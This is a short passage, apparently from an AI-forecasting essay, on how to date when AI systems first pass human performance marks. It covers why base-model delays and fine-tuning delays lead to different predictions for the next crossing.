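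A single date also makes comparisons simpler. AI Impacts' histories mostly record when a system first passed a human mark, not when its components became capable of doing so. Applying the same rule to language models keeps their crossing times comparable with those for chess and Go. It also avoids experiments that outsiders often can't run, such as sampling PaLM hundreds of times on every MATH problem.

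The distinction also matters when someone uses one crossing time to predict the next. If most of the delay came from waiting for a better base model, the next crossing may need another round of pre-training. If the base model had been available for 17 months before anyone tried the right fine-tuning, a similar improvement in another skill may need only a small dataset and someone who thinks to try it.
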